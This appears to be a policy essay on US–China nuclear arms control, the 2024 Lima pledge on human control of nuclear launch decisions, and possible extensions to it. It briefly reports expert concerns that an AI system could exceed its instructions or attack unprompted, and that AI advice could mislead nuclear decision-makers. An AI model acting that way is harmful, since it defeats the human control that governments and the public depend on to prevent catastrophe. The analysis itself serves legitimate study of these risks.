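China's State Council Information Office set out the government's position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). The government promised never to use nuclear weapons first, to keep its forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and to stay out of any arms race. It also listed early warning, "missile penetration" and rapid response among the abilities it is improving. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) contrasts these promises with American intelligence that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) points out that the government gave little explanation for the buildup.

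The most likely explanation is that China fears losing its ability to retaliate. A country that promises not to strike first needs enough warheads that some would survive a first strike and get past the enemy's defenses. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes several American threats to that ability in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026). One is Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defense project. Another is "left-of-launch" operations, which would use cyber and electronic attacks to disable missiles before launch. Jiang also worries that Starlink, the American commercial satellite network, could carry interceptors or jammers, though no such weapon exists now.

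AI could make a first strike more effective too. According to Jiang, some experts believe that AI favors the attacker so strongly that a fast strike could kill a country's leaders and paralyze all its means of retaliation. China's mobile missiles and submarines survive by hiding, and AI that searches satellite images or sonar recordings might find more of them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Chinese planners would worry about tracking and missile defense together. Suppose China had 600 warheads ready to use, an American first strike destroyed 80 percent of them, and missile defenses stopped half of the rest. Then 120 warheads would survive the strike and 60 would get through the defenses. If better tracking raised the share destroyed to 95 percent, only 30 would survive and 15 would get through.

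A firmer pledge on nuclear command would not remove the danger of software finding China's missiles, because ordinary intelligence agencies and conventional forces would run that software. This limits what Beijing would concede in return for such a pledge.

Secrecy also protects a smaller force, because an enemy cannot plan a reliable first strike without knowing how many weapons there are and where they are. In the white paper, the Chinese government argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most now, and that no single set of risk-reduction measures suits every nuclear power. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more detail about the arsenal "was never likely". The Lima statement suits this preference because it declares an intention and reveals nothing else. An exchange about who confirms a missile warning would reveal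 much more.

Chinese officials also distrust American motives. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, lists export controls, investment screening and limits on technology transfer that Washington has imposed "in the name of safeguarding national security". Beijing regards many of these controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). An American proposal to keep AI out of Chinese warning systems could look to Beijing like another such attempt. China also has military ambitions for AI, and its current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan notes.

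### What China could gain

A firmer pledge would support Xi's control of his own forces. Jiang says the human-control principle is meant to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions, so that the national leadership keeps absolute control of nuclear weapons. American discussions usually focus on the machines, but the reference to other people fits a political system that insists on central command. AI Frontiers goes further and attributes sole authority over a Chinese launch to Xi, which the official description leaves unclear.

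China also wants other countries to see it as a leader in writing rules for AI. The 2025 white paper gives new technologies their own chapter, and Mokry (2025) argues in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that Beijing now presents itself as a "rule-shaper" while accepting transparency only on its own terms. Xi would therefore be more likely to accept a proposal he could present as Chinese, or as jointly written, than an American text.

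According to AsiaOne, the Chinese foreign ministry handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same arms control department, while responsibility in Washington is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. This should make it easier for Chinese diplomats to discuss the two subjects together, but also to refuse to discuss AI when they are angry about a nuclear issue.

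### What the United States wants to protect, and what it could gain

American officials worry most about the growth of China's arsenal and its apparent move toward launch on warning. If China adopted that posture, a false alarm in a Chinese warning center could lead China to destroy American cities. The United States would therefore benefit from reliable Chinese warning software, whether or not it used AI, and would like to know how Chinese officers confirm an alarm.

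The administration is also reluctant to limit a technology in which it believes the United States is ahead. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and The News International reports his warning that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the AI talks to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a way to steer the talks away from direct military competition.

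Fear of losing the lead in AI is a weak objection to most rules on nuclear command, though it is a reasonable objection to limits on AI development. A ban on AI in launch orders would not slow any American laboratory or remove any product from sale.

The objection is stronger for early warning, where AI could improve detection. Depp and Scharre (2024) argued that AI could also make retaliatory forces more resilient. China has an even greater need than the United States for forces that can survive an attack, so a complete ban could deprive both countries of something they value.

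American doubts about verification would be hard to overcome. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) called on Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the existing pledge. Jiang, who favors a much longer list of commitments, concedes that his proposals "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances. Washington would have to accept some promises it could not check, as it did in Lima.

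### The wider argument over nuclear arms control

Trump wants a much larger nuclear agreement than the Lima statement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, and it had never covered China. In May Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing and received "a very positive response". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. An American official said in April that Washington had sent China and Russia detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm to Davenport that anyone had delivered a written text.

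Six days before the Shenzhen summit, the White House announced that Trump would raise nuclear reductions there (Hunnicutt and Ward, 2026, *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*). On the morning of the summit, Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would reduce the American arsenal by 2,000 (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). This is only Trump's version of the Chinese position.

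Such a deal would require only one side to make cuts, but it would not make the arsenals equal. If the United States removed 2,000 of its roughly 3,700 warheads, it would still have 1,700, nearly three times China's estimated 620. Trump nonetheless said after the summit that he loved the concept of limits but that giving up half an arsenal was "hard to do psychologically", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

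China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left this condition out of his published statement in Shenzhen. He may have become more flexible, or he may have wanted to be polite to his guests. China and the United States have at least had quiet contacts in 2026 about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

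Beijing may expect concessions just for attending talks. In *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, Feng argues that China promises dialogue, and threatens to leave it, to obtain concessions. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. By November 2026, a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan had been waiting most of the year for Trump's approval, and Trump had called it "a very good negotiating chip". The delay fits Feng's argument, although Trump could have other reasons for it.

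Negotiating an extension of the Lima statement within wider nuclear talks would bring in the officials who understand warning and launch systems, but progress on AI could then stop whenever the governments quarreled over Taiwan or warhead numbers. Separate talks on AI would be safer from those quarrels but might not include anyone with authority over nuclear forces.

### Where American and Chinese experts agree

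The paired essays that Brookings published in September 2026 show more agreement than the official positions do. Melanie Sisson and Jiang both want to stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself and to protect important civilian systems, which for Jiang include energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

According to AsiaOne's summary, Sisson is concerned that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If the system attacked a country, that country might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

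Jiang also worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and that the other country might interpret the response as an attack and retaliate. Sisson's rule that only humans may start such attacks might not prevent this, because the first government could believe it was only defending itself. Jiang's proposed hotline would help in such cases, while his shared definition of human control is meant to stop the two governments from using the same words to justify different levels of automation.

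In his May 2026 paper, Jiang proposed that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI systems in nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. Sisson's rule covers only who gives the order, so a human could still order such an attack. The two proposals match their authors' national interests. Jiang's ban would help protect China's smaller force from the left-of-launch operations that Chinese experts fear, while Sisson's rule would leave American commanders that option.

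Some Chinese experts would go further, to a pledge of no first use. Jiang reports their view that such a pledge simplifies nuclear command and relieves time pressure, and so addresses the root of the danger from AI. This reasoning is sound if a government waits until an attack has landed before it responds. But China seems to be acquiring the ability to launch on warning, and the pledge would not relieve time pressure if both sides prepared to fire before impact. The United States would also have to give up the threat to use nuclear weapons first, which its allies rely on to deter a large conventional attack. A joint promise not to launch on warning would address the problem more directly and require a real change from both governments.

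### Is the pledge empty?

Supporters regard the Lima statement as a first step that required few concessions. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that reaffirming human control would serve Trump's arms control goals. It wanted experts from both governments to discuss AI in nuclear operations next (CNAS, 2026). The Fudan scholars write that observers saw the statement as a significant sign that the official dialogue on AI could expand into wider strategic questions.

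AI Frontiers makes the strongest case against a firmer commitment. It argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing, calls for an end to "purely symbolic measures", and would rather limit hypersonic weapons, which leave leaders less time to respond. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since China is very unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects to contractors.

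So far the pledge has not led to a nuclear dialogue. The official nuclear talks had stalled before Lima and have not resumed. A second round of the AI dialogue never made it onto the agenda after Trump took office, according to Fudan University. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen could change this, but Trump's interest in cutting arsenals explains the announcement better than the Lima statement does. He had been seeking nuclear talks for months and is not known to have mentioned the pledge.

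Supporters can reply that a promise that one of the two governments ignored has not had a fair test. The statement has also been useful outside official talks. Jiang begins his recommendations by asking both leaders to reaffirm it, then builds more detailed rules on it. Before the Beijing summit, Wang (2026) reported in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two governments might move toward discussing the 2024 understanding in more detail. Chinese experts can propose limits on AI in nuclear command more safely now that Xi has accepted the principle. This benefit is much smaller than the one supporters hoped for.

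The critics are right that no public evidence shows either government planning to let AI order a nuclear strike. Their other claim, that the pledge lets both sides avoid stricter limits, has less support. Disputes over Taiwan and the size of the arsenals had blocked nuclear talks before the Lima statement, and neither government is known to have used the statement to reject a stricter proposal. The closest example is the US vote against the 2025 UN resolution, but Washington cited its own policy, which goes further than the Lima statement.

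Limits on hypersonic weapons would also be much harder to negotiate. China values weapons that can get past American missile defenses, and would probably demand limits on those defenses in return, but Trump is building more missile defenses. The Lima statement would not be the reason if the two governments failed to agree on hypersonic weapons.

Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) made a different criticism in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, arguing that human involvement alone was not enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command. AI Frontiers partly agrees, since it expects AI to mislead the people who decide. This is a reason to extend the pledge to AI warnings and advice rather than abandon it.

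### Which extensions suit both sides

The losses in the table are estimates based on what each government has said and built. The estimates for China are less certain because little is known about its command system.

| Extension | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the Lima sentence | None | None | Neither |
| No AI in launch orders | Very small; close to existing policy | Very small; supports central command | Neither |
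| Advance notice of missile launches | Very small; it has a similar agreement with Moscow | Small loss of secrecy about tests | China, slightly |
| One warning channel without machine learning | New limits on how officers use merged sensor data | Perhaps a new channel | Probably China |
| No AI ranking of nuclear options | Tools that Strategic Command wants | Unknown | Probably the United States |
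| No cyber disruption of nuclear command | A possible way to stop missiles before launch | Its own options against American networks | Probably the United States |
| Detailed exchange on warning procedures | Some secrecy | More secrecy, for a smaller force | China |
| Mutual no first use | A threat that protects allies | Little, if it keeps its existing promise | The United States |

The first three extensions suit both governments. China showed that it can accept launch notices when it warned several countries before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A standing agreement would make these voluntary warnings mandatory, which is probably what Chinese officials would resist.

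Jiang's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles would also take little away from either government today. He would start with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then seek a worldwide ban. Starting with a worldwide ban would be fairer, because a regional ban would favor China. China's land-based missiles could still reach the disputed areas, while the United States would lose a future option for operating there.

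He also suggests that China discuss the danger with Pakistan, and the United States with India. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to reveal anything about its own forces, and the talks could extend the principle of human control to two nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The harder extensions might be possible as a trade. The United States could promise not to disrupt Chinese nuclear command if China explained how its officers confirm a warning. China would gain some protection for its ability to retaliate, and the United States would learn how likely a false alarm was to lead to a launch. But each would fear being cheated, because China could not check that American hackers had stopped preparing an attack, and the United States could not be sure that China's explanation was true.
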